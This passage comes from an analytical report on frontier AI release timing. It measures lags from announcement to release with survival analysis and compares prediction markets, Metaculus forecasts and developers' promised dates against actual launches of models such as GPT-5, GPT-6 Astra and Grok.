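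Comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the frontier gives a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 15 points a year, the formula gives only 5 points for four months. An earlier version of the comparison found a gap of three months and about 7 points, also well above the formula's 3.75.

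Rounding can't explain differences that large. They probably arise partly because a much better model from a leading developer widens the gap by several points on the day it is released but doesn't change the lag, which is counted from when the frontier first reached the open model's score. The points in the two editions may also not be equivalent. The earlier edition compares 7 points to the step from o3 to GPT-5, but the later table puts that step at 2.7.

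Because progress has sped up, a shorter lag can now hide as much capability as a longer one did. At Epoch's rate of 8.3 points a year for the period before April 2024, GPT-4's seven-month lag amounted to 4.8 points. At the later rate of 15.5 points a year, the 105 days between first staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 amounted to 4.5 points, almost as much in half the time.

The second figure is probably too low because the formula assumes an average improvement, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted.

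## How long does it take from announcement to release?

Developers usually release a model on the day they announce it. When they announce it earlier, anyone can measure the delay by counting the days from the announcement until the public can use the model.

Models announced before they are released are the exception, and they can take months to come out. Of 14 well-known examples, eight came out 14 to 298 days after the announcement, four were never released, and two were still unreleased in November 2026. Based on this record, a model still unreleased 60 days after its announcement has about a one-in-five chance of coming out in the next 60 days.

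### Existing datasets

Nobody appears to have published a dataset of the lags between announcement and release. The closest is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, but it measures how much later a model reached the EU or UK than the United States. A model that reached every country four months after its announcement would therefore count as on time. By this measure, 11% of releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7% to the UK.

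Other datasets don't record the announcement date separately. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists 47 models and, where possible, uses the date they were announced on the developer's website as the release date. That is reasonable for a study of how people react to new models, but it makes every lag between announcement and release zero. Epoch AI gives each model a version release date and a publication date, but either may differ from the date the developer first mentioned the model.

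*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when people can use it on the developer's servers, when they can download its weights, and when a particular group of users can run it. The last two dates can be far apart. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

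Commey also gives the time from announcement to published weights for five models. It was 264 days for GPT-2, 11 for Kimi K3, and zero for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The figure for gpt-oss would be 127 days if counted from 31 March, when OpenAI said it would release an open-weight model.

### When the clock starts and stops

The times in the table below are counted from the date when a developer or its chief executive first says publicly that a particular model is coming. The model doesn't need to have its final name yet, so OpenAI's statement of 31 March counts. Rumours and leaks are excluded.

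This rule still leaves some hard cases, such as Grok 4.5. Elon Musk first disclosed xAI's V9 base model in late May 2026. On 28 June he said that Grok 4.5, which is built on V9, was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The later date is the better start for Grok 4.5 because a developer can build several products on one base model. Using the earlier date would make the lag about a month longer.

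The time from announcement to release ends when a model becomes generally available, even if only to paying customers. A public preview counts as release, but access for selected partners doesn't. Google's Gemini 4 Argon therefore counts as released from mid-October 2026, although Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that people on the free plan still couldn't use it. The release date doesn't change if a developer later withdraws the model.

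For some models, the lag depends on whether a customer needs the weights. Mistral, a French developer, opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The lag was zero for customers who could use Mistral's servers and 23 days for those who needed to run the model privately. Kimi K3 was also available on its developer's servers from the first day. Neither model is in the table, because the public could use both as soon as they were announced.

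The wait also depends on location. GovAI found that customers in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the Claude 3 Opus web app, when the model was the highest-scoring on Epoch's index. Developers in the EU could use the same model through the API from the start. The table uses the date when a model first became generally available in any country.

Developers often keep training a model after announcing it, which also makes it hard to say what counts as the same model. Mistral gave Large 4 more reinforcement learning in the three weeks between previewing it and releasing its weights. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose by 13 percentage points to 41%. Google went further with Gemini 3.5 Pro, changing the training data in late June 2026, more than a month after announcing the model, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays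 due to coding performance*, which cites Bloomberg.

In the table, a model counts as released if the developer presents the released version as the model it announced, even if that version has had more training. A successor with a different name doesn't count, so Fable 5 isn't treated as the release of Claude Mythos Preview. If the announced and released versions had to be identical, few early announcements would have a matching release.

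### Fourteen models announced ahead of release

| Model | Announced | First access for selected outsiders | General availability | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | May 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | no exact date | 8 February 2024 | 64 |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 |
| GPT-4o's voice mode | 13 May 2024 | 30 July 2024 | 24 September 2024 | 134 |
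| Claude 3.5 Opus | 20 June 2024 | none known | never | – |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | no exact date | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | 31 March 2025 | none known | 5 August 2025 | 127 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5 April 2025 | none known | never | – |
| Grok 5 | by August 2025 | none known | not by 10 November 2026 | over 430 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | never | – |
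| Gemini 3.5 Pro | 19 May 2026 | no exact date | never | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 8 September 2026 | about 32 |
| Grok 4.8 | by 14 September 2026 | none known | not by 10 November 2026 | at least 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | about 14 October 2026 | about 14 |

Two of these are not ordinary language models. Sora generates video, and the voice mode is a feature of GPT-4o, whose text version came out on the day of the announcement.

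GPT-6 Astra has the least clear dates of the eight released models. OpenAI discussed it by name in August, telling Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). At the launch on 3 September, Axios reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get the model "in the coming days". TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* described that rollout as still under way about five days later. The table uses 8 September, but any date up to early October would give the same estimates below.

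The dates for the two Grok models are also approximate. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reports that on 14 September Musk expected Grok 4.8 to finish training that week and then start reinforcement learning. He may have named the model earlier, which would make its lag longer. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that on 10 November the model was still in reinforcement learning and Musk planned a "soft rollout" to a limited group that week. Grok 5 was also unreleased.

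Developers rarely announce that they have abandoned a model. Google did so for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but only on the day it announced Argon, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for later in 2024, then released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 instead. Meta previewed Behemoth while it was still in training and eventually moved on to its Muse models.

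### Limited access comes much sooner

Five of the 14 models have an exact date for the first outside access: Sora, GPT-4o's voice mode, Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon. Their median lag from announcement to limited access is zero days. Their median lag from announcement to general availability is 134 days, if Mythos Preview's lag is counted as the longest.

The first median is so short partly because developers often announce a model when they give it to partners. When Google announced Argon, it gave access to selected cybersecurity partners through Fairwind, a programme that vets organisations and approves particular teams. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google gave no date for a public release. Someone who had forecast Argon's release by the end of September could have claimed to be right on 30 September, although most paying customers could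 not use the model until two weeks later.

Limited access doesn't guarantee that a general release will follow. Google cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro even though, according to *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro as coding improvements fall short*, it was testing the model with partners. GovAI lists GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos as recent models that have only been available through limited access.

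Access can also keep widening for months after a general release. In December 2026, OpenAI agreed to keep its models on Grok Build, SpaceX's coding tool. Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build* reports that the deal would open Astra to more developers and businesses three months after its launch.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that limited and closed access to language models had become more common since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, especially for large companies' more powerful models. Forecasters therefore need to specify which kind of access to a frontier model they are predicting.

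### What holds up an announced model

A developer with a finished model has good reason to release it quickly. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. If Ball is right, a developer that names a model and then goes months without releasing it is probably held up by a problem rather than waiting for a good moment.

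Safety concerns often delay a release. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. On 12 July 2025, it delayed its open-weight model for more safety tests, the second delay that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). By then, 103 days had passed since the announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "not yet sure" how long the tests would take. The model came out 24 days later.

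Other models are delayed because they aren't good enough yet. Google tried to improve Gemini 3.5 Pro's coding with new training data, but the results were disappointing. Musk called Grok 4.8 "not yet incredible" in November. Grok 4.7 was late too, possibly because its reinforcement learning had penalised long answers too heavily, which taught the model to give up on hard tasks too soon and check its work carelessly.

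A fixed event date can lead a developer to announce a model before it is ready. Google introduced the Gemini 3.5 series at its annual developer conference on 19 May 2026. It released the smaller 3.5 Flash that day, but 3.5 Pro was only in internal use, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. If Google had waited to announce Pro until it was ready, Pro would not have been listed as delayed, and outsiders would not have known how long its problems lasted.

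Regulation explains many of the regional delays in GovAI's dataset but few of the lags in the table. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 of 68 late or missing European releases. Government involvement may delay more releases from now on. Google was taking part in a voluntary US process for pre-release access to models when it announced Argon, and Ball's comment about weekly losses was part of a complaint about government limits on who can use new models.

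### Choosing the right comparison

Suppose developers announce 100 models in a year, releasing 90 the same day and the other ten 150 days later. The median lag is zero, which is a good forecast for a model nobody has announced yet. But once a developer has announced a model without releasing it the same day, only the ten delayed models can help predict how long it will take. The average lag over all 100 models is no better as a forecast, because it is 15 days and none of the models took that long or close to it.

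This is the reference-class problem. A model belongs to many groups of past cases, and the forecast depends on which group the forecaster picks.

Google's releases in summer 2026 show how wrong a forecast can be when it is based on the wrong set of past releases. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September, three weeks after 3.7 Flash. All four Flash models came out on schedule or had no public schedule, so someone who judged Google by its recent releases would have expected 3.5 Pro within weeks. But Google had announced 3.5 Pro at the start of those 106 days, and 28 days after they ended, it confirmed that it would never release the model.

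Google has since gone back to releasing models when it announces them. In November it launched Gemini 4 Neon, which is faster and cheaper than Gemini 4 Carbon, and started rolling it out the same day, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*. This is some evidence of how soon Google's next model will follow its announcement, but very little evidence of when Google will release a model it has already announced.

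A forecaster could narrow the group further, for example to models still in training when their developer announced them. That would exclude Sora and Argon, which outsiders could already use, and keep Behemoth and Grok 4.8. The comparison would probably be fairer, but it would leave very few of the 14 cases to calculate from.

### Including the models that never came out

The eight released models took a median of 122 days from announcement to release. That is too low an estimate for a model whose outcome is still unknown, because it leaves out models that have not yet been released and models that developers abandoned.

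Grok 4.8's lag is censored, meaning that we know it is at least 57 days but not its full length. Leaving the model out would discard that information, and recording its lag as 57 days would treat it as released. The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both mistakes by counting each model until its release or the end of the observation period.

The method works through the release days in order. On each one, it takes the share of models that stayed unreleased among those that could still have come out, then multiplies the shares together:

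S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all release days up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of models still unreleased t days after announcement. For each release day, d is the number of models that came out, and n is the number still unreleased and under observation just before that day.

Cancelled models need different treatment from Grok 4.8 because we know they will never be released. They stay in n for the whole calculation, as if their lag were infinite. Grok 5 also stays in n throughout, because observation of it continued past the last release in the table, so only Grok 4.8 leaves partway through.

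| Day | Unreleased just before | What happened | Multiply by | Share still unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | Argon released | 13/14 | 93% |
| 32 | 13 | Astra released | 12/13 | 86% |
| 57 | 12 | Grok 4.8 leaves the count | – | 86% |
| 64 | 11 | Gemini Ultra released | 10/11 | 78% |
| 117 | 10 | o3 released | 9/10 | 70% |
| 127 | 9 | OpenAI's open-weight model released | 8/9 | 62% |
| 134 | 8 | GPT-4o's voice mode released | 7/8 | 55% |
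| 264 | 7 | GPT-2 released | 6/7 | 47% |
| 298 | 6 | Sora released | 5/6 | 39% |

The estimated median time from announcement to release is 264 days, the point at which the share of models still unreleased falls below half. That is more than twice the median for released models alone. An estimated 39% of models are still unreleased at day 298, and the table shows no releases after that.

For a model that is still unreleased after 60 days, the chance of release in the next 60 is:

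1 − S(120)/S(60) = 1 − 0.701/0.857 ≈ 18%

Dividing by S(60) removes the models that were already out by day 60. Counting directly gives the same answer. Of the 11 models still unreleased and under observation on day 60, two (Gemini Ultra and o3) came out by day 120, which is 18%. A forecaster who left out the models that never came out would count two out of six and get 33%.

Many calculations of this kind drop a cancelled case on the day of its cancellation, just as this one drops Grok 4.8. Doing that here gives 20%, which is the estimated chance of release for a model that its developer won't cancel in the meantime. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has already given up on a model, so 18% is the better starting point.

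A quite different method gives almost the same result. It assumes that an announced model has the same chance of coming out every day until it is released or cancelled. Commey makes the same kind of assumption about how long attackers and defenders need to get a substitute for a restricted model. The daily chance is then the number of releases divided by the total days of waiting. The waits for the 14 models total about 2,440 days, if those for Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth and Mythos Preview ended when their developers released successors. Eight releases in 2,440 days gives a chance of 0.33% a day, or 18% over any 60 days.

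The two methods differ for models that have waited a long time. With a constant daily chance, a model that has waited a year is as likely to come out in the next 60 days as one that has waited two months. Kaplan–Meier gives no estimate that far out, because nothing in the table came out after day 298. Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth and Grok 5 together spent about 250 days unreleased beyond that point, and a constant rate would have produced only 0.8 releases on average in that time. The fact that none came out is therefore weak evidence that a release becomes less likely as an announcement ages.

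### How far to trust one in five

The 18% depends on two releases. If the 11 models were a random sample, the 90% interval for the true chance would run from 3% to 47%. The constant-rate method uses all eight releases and gives a narrower interval, 9% to 30%, but only because it assumes that the chance of release stays the same however long a model has been waiting.

The chance also depends heavily on the length of the window. OpenAI's open-weight model and GPT-4o's voice mode came out on days 127 and 134, just too late to count. Extending the window from 60 days to 74 would include both and double the chance to four in 11, or 36%. A forecaster should be suspicious of any argument that depends on the exact figure for one window.

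The estimate also depends on when Grok 4.8 is released. A release between day 60 and day 120 would make the estimate three in 12, or 25%. If the model is still unreleased on day 120, the estimate becomes two in 12, or 17%.

The 14 cases are not a random sample either. People remember Sora's ten-month wait better than a model that arrived two weeks after its first mention, so the table has probably missed some short lags. Adding two models that came out within 57 days would cut the estimated median from 264 days to 134. It would not change the 18%, because those models would already have been out by day 60. The estimate for a model that is already late is therefore more reliable in this respect than the estimate for a newly announced one.

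Release records also differ greatly between developers. OpenAI released all six of its models in the table, while other developers released only two of their eight, both from Google. The difference is small between days 60 and 120, when OpenAI released one of the five models it still had unreleased on day 60 and the other developers released one of six. OpenAI then released its other four by day 298, but the other developers released none of their remaining five. If an OpenAI model is still unreleased on day 60, the evidence therefore favours a long wait over a cancellation. But six models is a small sample, and the table would miss any that OpenAI dropped before announcing them.

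The lag between announcement and release may be getting shorter. The six models released between 2019 and 2025 each took at least 64 days, while Astra and Argon took about 32 and 14 days. But a model announced in August 2026 could not have been released after a 200-day lag by December, so the recent models that have been released were bound to have short lags. The other three models announced since April 2026, Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.5 Pro and Grok 4.8, had not reached general availability when last reported. Five cases are too few to tell whether developers have become faster or only more likely to replace a model that has problems.

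Whether a model is released or replaced by a successor matters more for forecasting a product than for forecasting what the public will be able to do with AI. If a successor counts as a release, the lag is 63 days for Mythos Preview (replaced by Fable 5) and about 148 days for Gemini 3.5 Pro (replaced by Argon). The estimated median lag then falls from 264 days to 134, and the chance of release between day 60 and day 120 rises from 18% to 27%. However, the successor may not match the model it replaces. Argon is larger than Google's earlier Pro models, and Fable 5's filters block some of what Mythos Preview could do.

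## How well have release dates been predicted?

For GPT-4 and GPT-5, the last forecasts before launch were within a week of the release date. Forecasts made about a year or more ahead were wrong by six months to almost a year, too early for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and too late for GPT-6. Developers' own dates were mostly too early.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate how likely each possible date is, and the site combines their estimates. The day after GPT-4 came out, H559 (2023) asked other users *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* A second question, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024), opened on 28 March 2024. Both resolved to 7 August 2025, when OpenAI announced and released GPT-5.

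The table compares forecasts from different times with what happened. The GPT-6 row uses the day OpenAI started rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

| Question | Time of forecast | Median forecast | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 announcement | September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 205 days too early |
| GPT-4 announcement | final | 18 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 4 days too late |
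| GPT-5 announcement | December 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 347 days too early |
| GPT-5 announcement | between December 2024 and March 2025 | 5 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 33 days too early |
| GPT-5 announcement | final | 14 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 days too late |
| GPT-5 availability | final | 12 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 5 days too late |
| GPT-6 release | October 2025 | 9 March 2027 | 3 September 2026 | 187 days too late |

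The first row comes from *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021). Metaculus resolved that question as ambiguous ten weeks before GPT-4 came out, so the forecast's seven-month error doesn't count against anyone's score. The December 2023 figure comes from *When will GPT5 be announced?* (Metaculus, 2023), a version of the question tied to whether a deepfake attempt would make major news that year. Metaculus users expected GPT-5 in about eight months, but it took 19.

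Traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, were also too early. On 20 September 2024, traders in *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave GPT-5 a 62% chance of release before March 2025. By 29 November, Manifold showed only a 7% chance of a release before 2025. Leaks hadn't helped traders predict the date. *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* quotes a news report that a chief executive had already seen a version of "GPT-5", but OpenAI didn't release a model under that name until a year after that summer.

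The final Metaculus forecast for GPT-5 was less accurate than its seven-day error suggests. Metaculus lists the middle half of the forecast as 30 July to 12 September, which leaves a 25% chance of a release before 30 July. If these figures date from just before the announcement, those earlier dates had already passed, and some users had presumably not updated their answers. Spreading the probability evenly between the published quartiles puts about 38% of it before the actual release on 7 August. Excluding that 38% moves the median to the original 69th percentile, or about 5 September, which is a month too late.

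Metaculus also scores forecasts over the whole time a question is open, comparing them with a guess that treats every allowed date as equally likely. A score of zero means the forecasts did no better than that guess. The forecasts for GPT-5's announcement scored 7.0, and those in the version of the question that closed in 2023 scored −3.1. For most of the two and a half years before GPT-5, then, the combined forecast was little help in predicting the date.

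### GPT-6

After GPT-5, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected the next release too late. *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) is a Metaculus question opened two weeks after GPT-5's launch. Three copies of the question from that autumn show median forecasts of 9 March, 6 May and 27 May 2027, which were 187, 245 and 266 days too late. Only 15 to 17 people had answered, so one or two changed forecasts could have moved the median by weeks.

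The actual date also fell before all three published ranges, the earliest of which began on 26 September 2026. Each range covers only the middle half of its forecast, so a quarter of outcomes should fall before it. A single early release is therefore a modest miss, and the three copies of the question count as one case because largely the same people made the forecasts. Metaculus's official resolution is unconfirmed, but on a plain reading of the title, GPT-6 Astra resolves the question to early September 2026.

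The forecasters still did better than if they had assumed that GPT-6 would take 877 days, as the previous generation did. That assumption gives a release date of 1 January 2028, which is 485 days too late. Their forecast was earlier than that, but later than the actual release.

Prediction markets gave low odds of a release until shortly before the launch. On 9 May 2026, Manifold showed a 9% chance of GPT-6 coming out before June, and it didn't. On 15 August, a contract on GPT-6 coming out by 15 September traded at 21 cents on Polymarket, a real-money market, according to the price-tracking site Orrery. The contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so that price implies a chance of about 21%. By then OpenAI had been talking about Astra by name for two weeks, and paying customers got it about three weeks later.

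### Dates that developers promised

Developers know more than outsiders about their own models, but they also have reasons to sound optimistic. The table below shows seven release dates that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk gave in public. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and some reports call it SpaceXAI. In the table, "a couple of weeks" means 14 days and "a few months" means three months.

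| Model | Promise made | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4 April 2025 | about 18 April 2025 | 16 April, 2 days early |
| GPT-5 | 4 April 2025 | about 4 July 2025 | 7 August, 34 days late |
| Grok 5 | 7 August 2025 | by 31 December 2025 | at least 314 days late |
| Grok 5 | November 2025 | by 31 March 2026 | at least 224 days late |
| Grok 4.5 | by 8 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | July, apparently on time |
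| Grok 4.6 | by 28 July 2026 | about 7 August 2026 | 12 August, 5 days late |
| Grok 4.7 | about 2 September 2026 | about 12 September 2026 | week of 21 September, at least 9 days late |

Developers missed five of the seven promised dates, or four of six if Grok 5 counts once. The only early release came two days before its promised date. Most of the dates that developers met, or nearly met, were very close when announced. *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Musk's date for Grok 4.5 was one day away, and *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) reported the date for Grok 4.6 ten days ahead.

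Release dates can be wrong even when predicted only ten days ahead. According to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, Musk expected Grok 4.7 around 12 September. It took about twice as long as he had said. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* reports that in June he had promised to train an entirely new model each month until the end of the year. xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in successive months, but they were not the series of models trained from scratch that he had promised.

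On 12 February 2025, Altman said OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. On 4 April, he reversed this plan and promised o3 within a couple of weeks. OpenAI released o3 on its own 63 days after the February statement, so anyone who had relied on that statement would have wrongly ruled out a separate release. Altman's promise of GPT-5 in "a few months" was too vague to be far wrong. The error is 34 days if "a few" means three, but only three days if it means four.

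In the 15 months from August 2025 to November 2026, the wait Musk expected for Grok 5 shrank by only about two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* quotes his August 2025 post, which put the model less than five months away. That November, he was aiming for the first quarter of 2026. By June 2026, he had missed that date too and had not mentioned the launch since, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*. On 10 November 2026, IBTimes UK reported his prediction that Grok 5 should surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months".

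Traders were more sceptical of Grok 5 than Musk was. On 25 April 2026, Orrery's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?* showed a price of 9 cents, and the deadline passed without a release. At the constant rate of 0.33% a day from the 14 models announced ahead, the chance of a release in the same 66 days was about 19%. The result slightly favours the traders, but only $237 had changed hands in the previous day, so one person could have moved the price. Another contract, on a general release of Anthropic's Mythos before 2027, stood at 13 to 14 cents on 2 September. In November, Anthropic still required users of the newest version, Mythos 5.2, to be verified.

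### Comparing three simple rules

A forecaster without access to a good market could follow one of three simple rules:

- Believe the developer's date.
- Assume that the gap since the last comparable release will equal the one before it.
- Add the median wait for models announced ahead, 264 days, to the announcement date.

For Grok 4.7, the second rule gives a release date of 15 September. It adds 34 days to Grok 4.6's release on 12 August, because Grok 4.6 came out 34 days after Grok 4.5 (assuming Grok 4.5 arrived on its promised date, 9 July). The third rule counts from 28 July, by which time Musk had named the model, and gives 18 April 2027.

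The table applies the rules to four cases that have all three inputs. For GPT-5, the announcement is Altman's statement of 12 February 2025.

| Model | Developer's date | Last interval repeated | 264 days from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 days too late | 48 days too early | 147 days too late |
| GPT-5 | 34 days too early | 143 days too late | 88 days too late |
| Grok 4.7 | at least 9 days too early | at least 6 days too early | up to 209 days too late |
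| Grok 5 (August 2025 promise) | at least 314 days too early | at least 347 days too early | at least 196 days too early |

For the three released models, taking 21 September as Grok 4.7's release date, the average errors are 15, 66 and 148 days, and the developer's date is clearly the most accurate. For Grok 5, the 264-day rule comes closest, though it still gave a date in April 2026.

The comparison favors developers because they gave the dates for o3 and Grok 4.7 only 14 and 10 days ahead, while the other two rules could have produced a forecast much earlier. It also favors the 264-day rule because the median was calculated partly from o3 and Grok 5, and nobody could have calculated it in 2025.

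The interval rule depends heavily on which earlier releases count as comparable. Its GPT-5 forecast assumes the same 1,020-day gap as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while its o3 forecast assumes the same 84-day gap as between o1-preview and o1. The forecast date for o3 had passed five weeks before Altman's April promise to release o3.

Four cases, two of them from the same company, are too few to rank the rules. They suggest that a specific release date a week or two away is somewhat reliable if a few days are added. Musk's end-of-year date for Grok 5 was about five months away when he promised it, and the long waits for other delayed models would have been a useful warning. None of the rules included the probability that a model would never be released.

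### When the question is about a name

In the last days before GPT-6 Astra's launch, most of the uncertainty on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, was about the model's name. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) compared two Kalshi markets on 2 September. The market that paid if OpenAI released Astra under any name before 1 October had a midpoint price of 98.5 cents. The one that paid only for a model called "GPT-6 or greater" had a midpoint price of 88 cents.

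A release called GPT-6 Astra would pay in both markets, and one called GPT-5.7 would pay only in the first. Dividing the prices therefore gives the chance that traders put on the name, given a release:

0.88 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 89%

That morning, the GPT-6 contract had traded as low as 17 cents while the Astra contract stayed above 90. Around midday, the GPT-6 contract jumped to more than 80 cents. Hari found no public statement that could explain the jump, and OpenAI had never officially used the name. He gave the public evidence to six AI models without showing them the prices, and their median probability for the name was 39%. The next day, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Someone may have traded on inside knowledge of the name, or the buyers may have guessed well. Either way, the price rose more than 60 cents in a few hours with no news about what the model could do.

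OpenAI had made the opposite choice in 2025, when it released a large model on 27 February as GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. A mid-2024 comment on *Zachary's Shortform* had predicted that the large model then in training would not be good enough for the GPT-5 name, and that OpenAI would call it something like GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, the Metaculus question would have resolved 161 days earlier, with no difference in the models or their abilities. The median of 5 July would then have been 128 days too late instead of 33 days too early. Manifold's odds from September 2024, which imply a median around 11 February, would have been off by about two weeks instead of almost six months.

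Question writers know about this problem. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* accepted a successor to GPT-4 under any name but excluded updates such as GPT-4.5. (Its forecasters gave GPT-5 a 2% chance of coming out in 2023, and it did not come out that year.) Manifold counted a model with another name only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one people had been expecting. These rules allow for an unexpected name, but someone still has to decide what counts as a successor.

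xAI's plans for summer 2026 raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch* describes Grok 4.6 as a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.7 as one with 2.1 trillion. If Musk had skipped a number for the smaller model and called the larger one Grok 4.6, a question about Grok 4.6 would have resolved in late September instead of on 12 August.

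### Asking about performance instead

A question can also avoid names by asking when a model will reach some standard of performance. FutureSearch, an online forecasting service, does this for OpenAI's next "step change" in *By what date will OpenAI release a model that is widely regarded*. The model must lead on more than half of the major benchmarks at once and keep that lead for at least four weeks. FutureSearch's median forecast is 31 March 2028, with a 10% chance of release by 15 January 2027, a 25% chance by 15 June 2027, and at least a 10% chance that such a model is never released.

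The case for an early date is based on models that the public can't use yet. OpenAI has said that internal models in training since 28 August are significantly more capable than Astra, and one of them scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, compared with Astra's 0.594. Leaks also mentioned a model called GPT-6.2, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor results in alignment tests, so a strong internal model may not reach the public quickly.

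FutureSearch's main reason for expecting a long wait is the pace of other companies' releases. It says leading developers bring out new models every two to six weeks. If rival releases came at random at those average intervals, and each one ended OpenAI's lead, the chance of 28 days without one would be:

- every two weeks: e^(−28/14) ≈ 14%
- every six weeks: e^(−28/42) ≈ 51%

Not every release would end the lead, so the real chance is higher. But the calculation shows how a faster release pace can delay the forecast date even as capabilities improve, because OpenAI has to stay ahead as well as reach the forecast capability level.

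A second version from FutureSearch gives 46% by the end of 2027 and 62% by the end of 2028. Interpolating linearly between those figures puts 50% at the end of March 2028, the same as the first median. The forecasts are consistent, but their agreement isn't independent evidence because FutureSearch adjusted both to match related questions.

The performance standard also still requires some of the judgement it was meant to remove, because somebody must choose the major benchmarks and decide whether a model is "widely regarded" as a step change. In one comparison cited by FutureSearch, Astra scored 56.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.6, even though OpenAI was strong in mathematics. Including more mathematics benchmarks could bring the date forward without any change in the models.

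## What goes wrong when capability is plotted against release date?

Questions about performance avoid the problem of names, but most performance forecasts still rely on release dates. The forecaster plots each model's capability against its release date, fits a line and extends it. The slope depends on how fast developers improve their models, but also on how long they wait to release them and which ones they release.

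### Why forecasters use release dates

Release dates are public, but developers of closed models rarely publish training compute and almost never say when training ended. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 models, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026, to see how much data a forecaster would have for plotting capability against compute instead. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

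| Models in the audit | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| 35 open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Costa has no compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026, so a line fitted to the seven would leave out the newest models. The 62 models are a hand-picked sample. A larger sample might contain more than seven such cases, but the compute estimates for its closed models would have the same gaps.

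Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release date for their forecasts because they couldn't get the compute figures. They see no inherent reason why release date should affect performance, but they think it works as a stand-in for better algorithms and growing compute, since both have improved steadily.

### Does release date predict better than compute?

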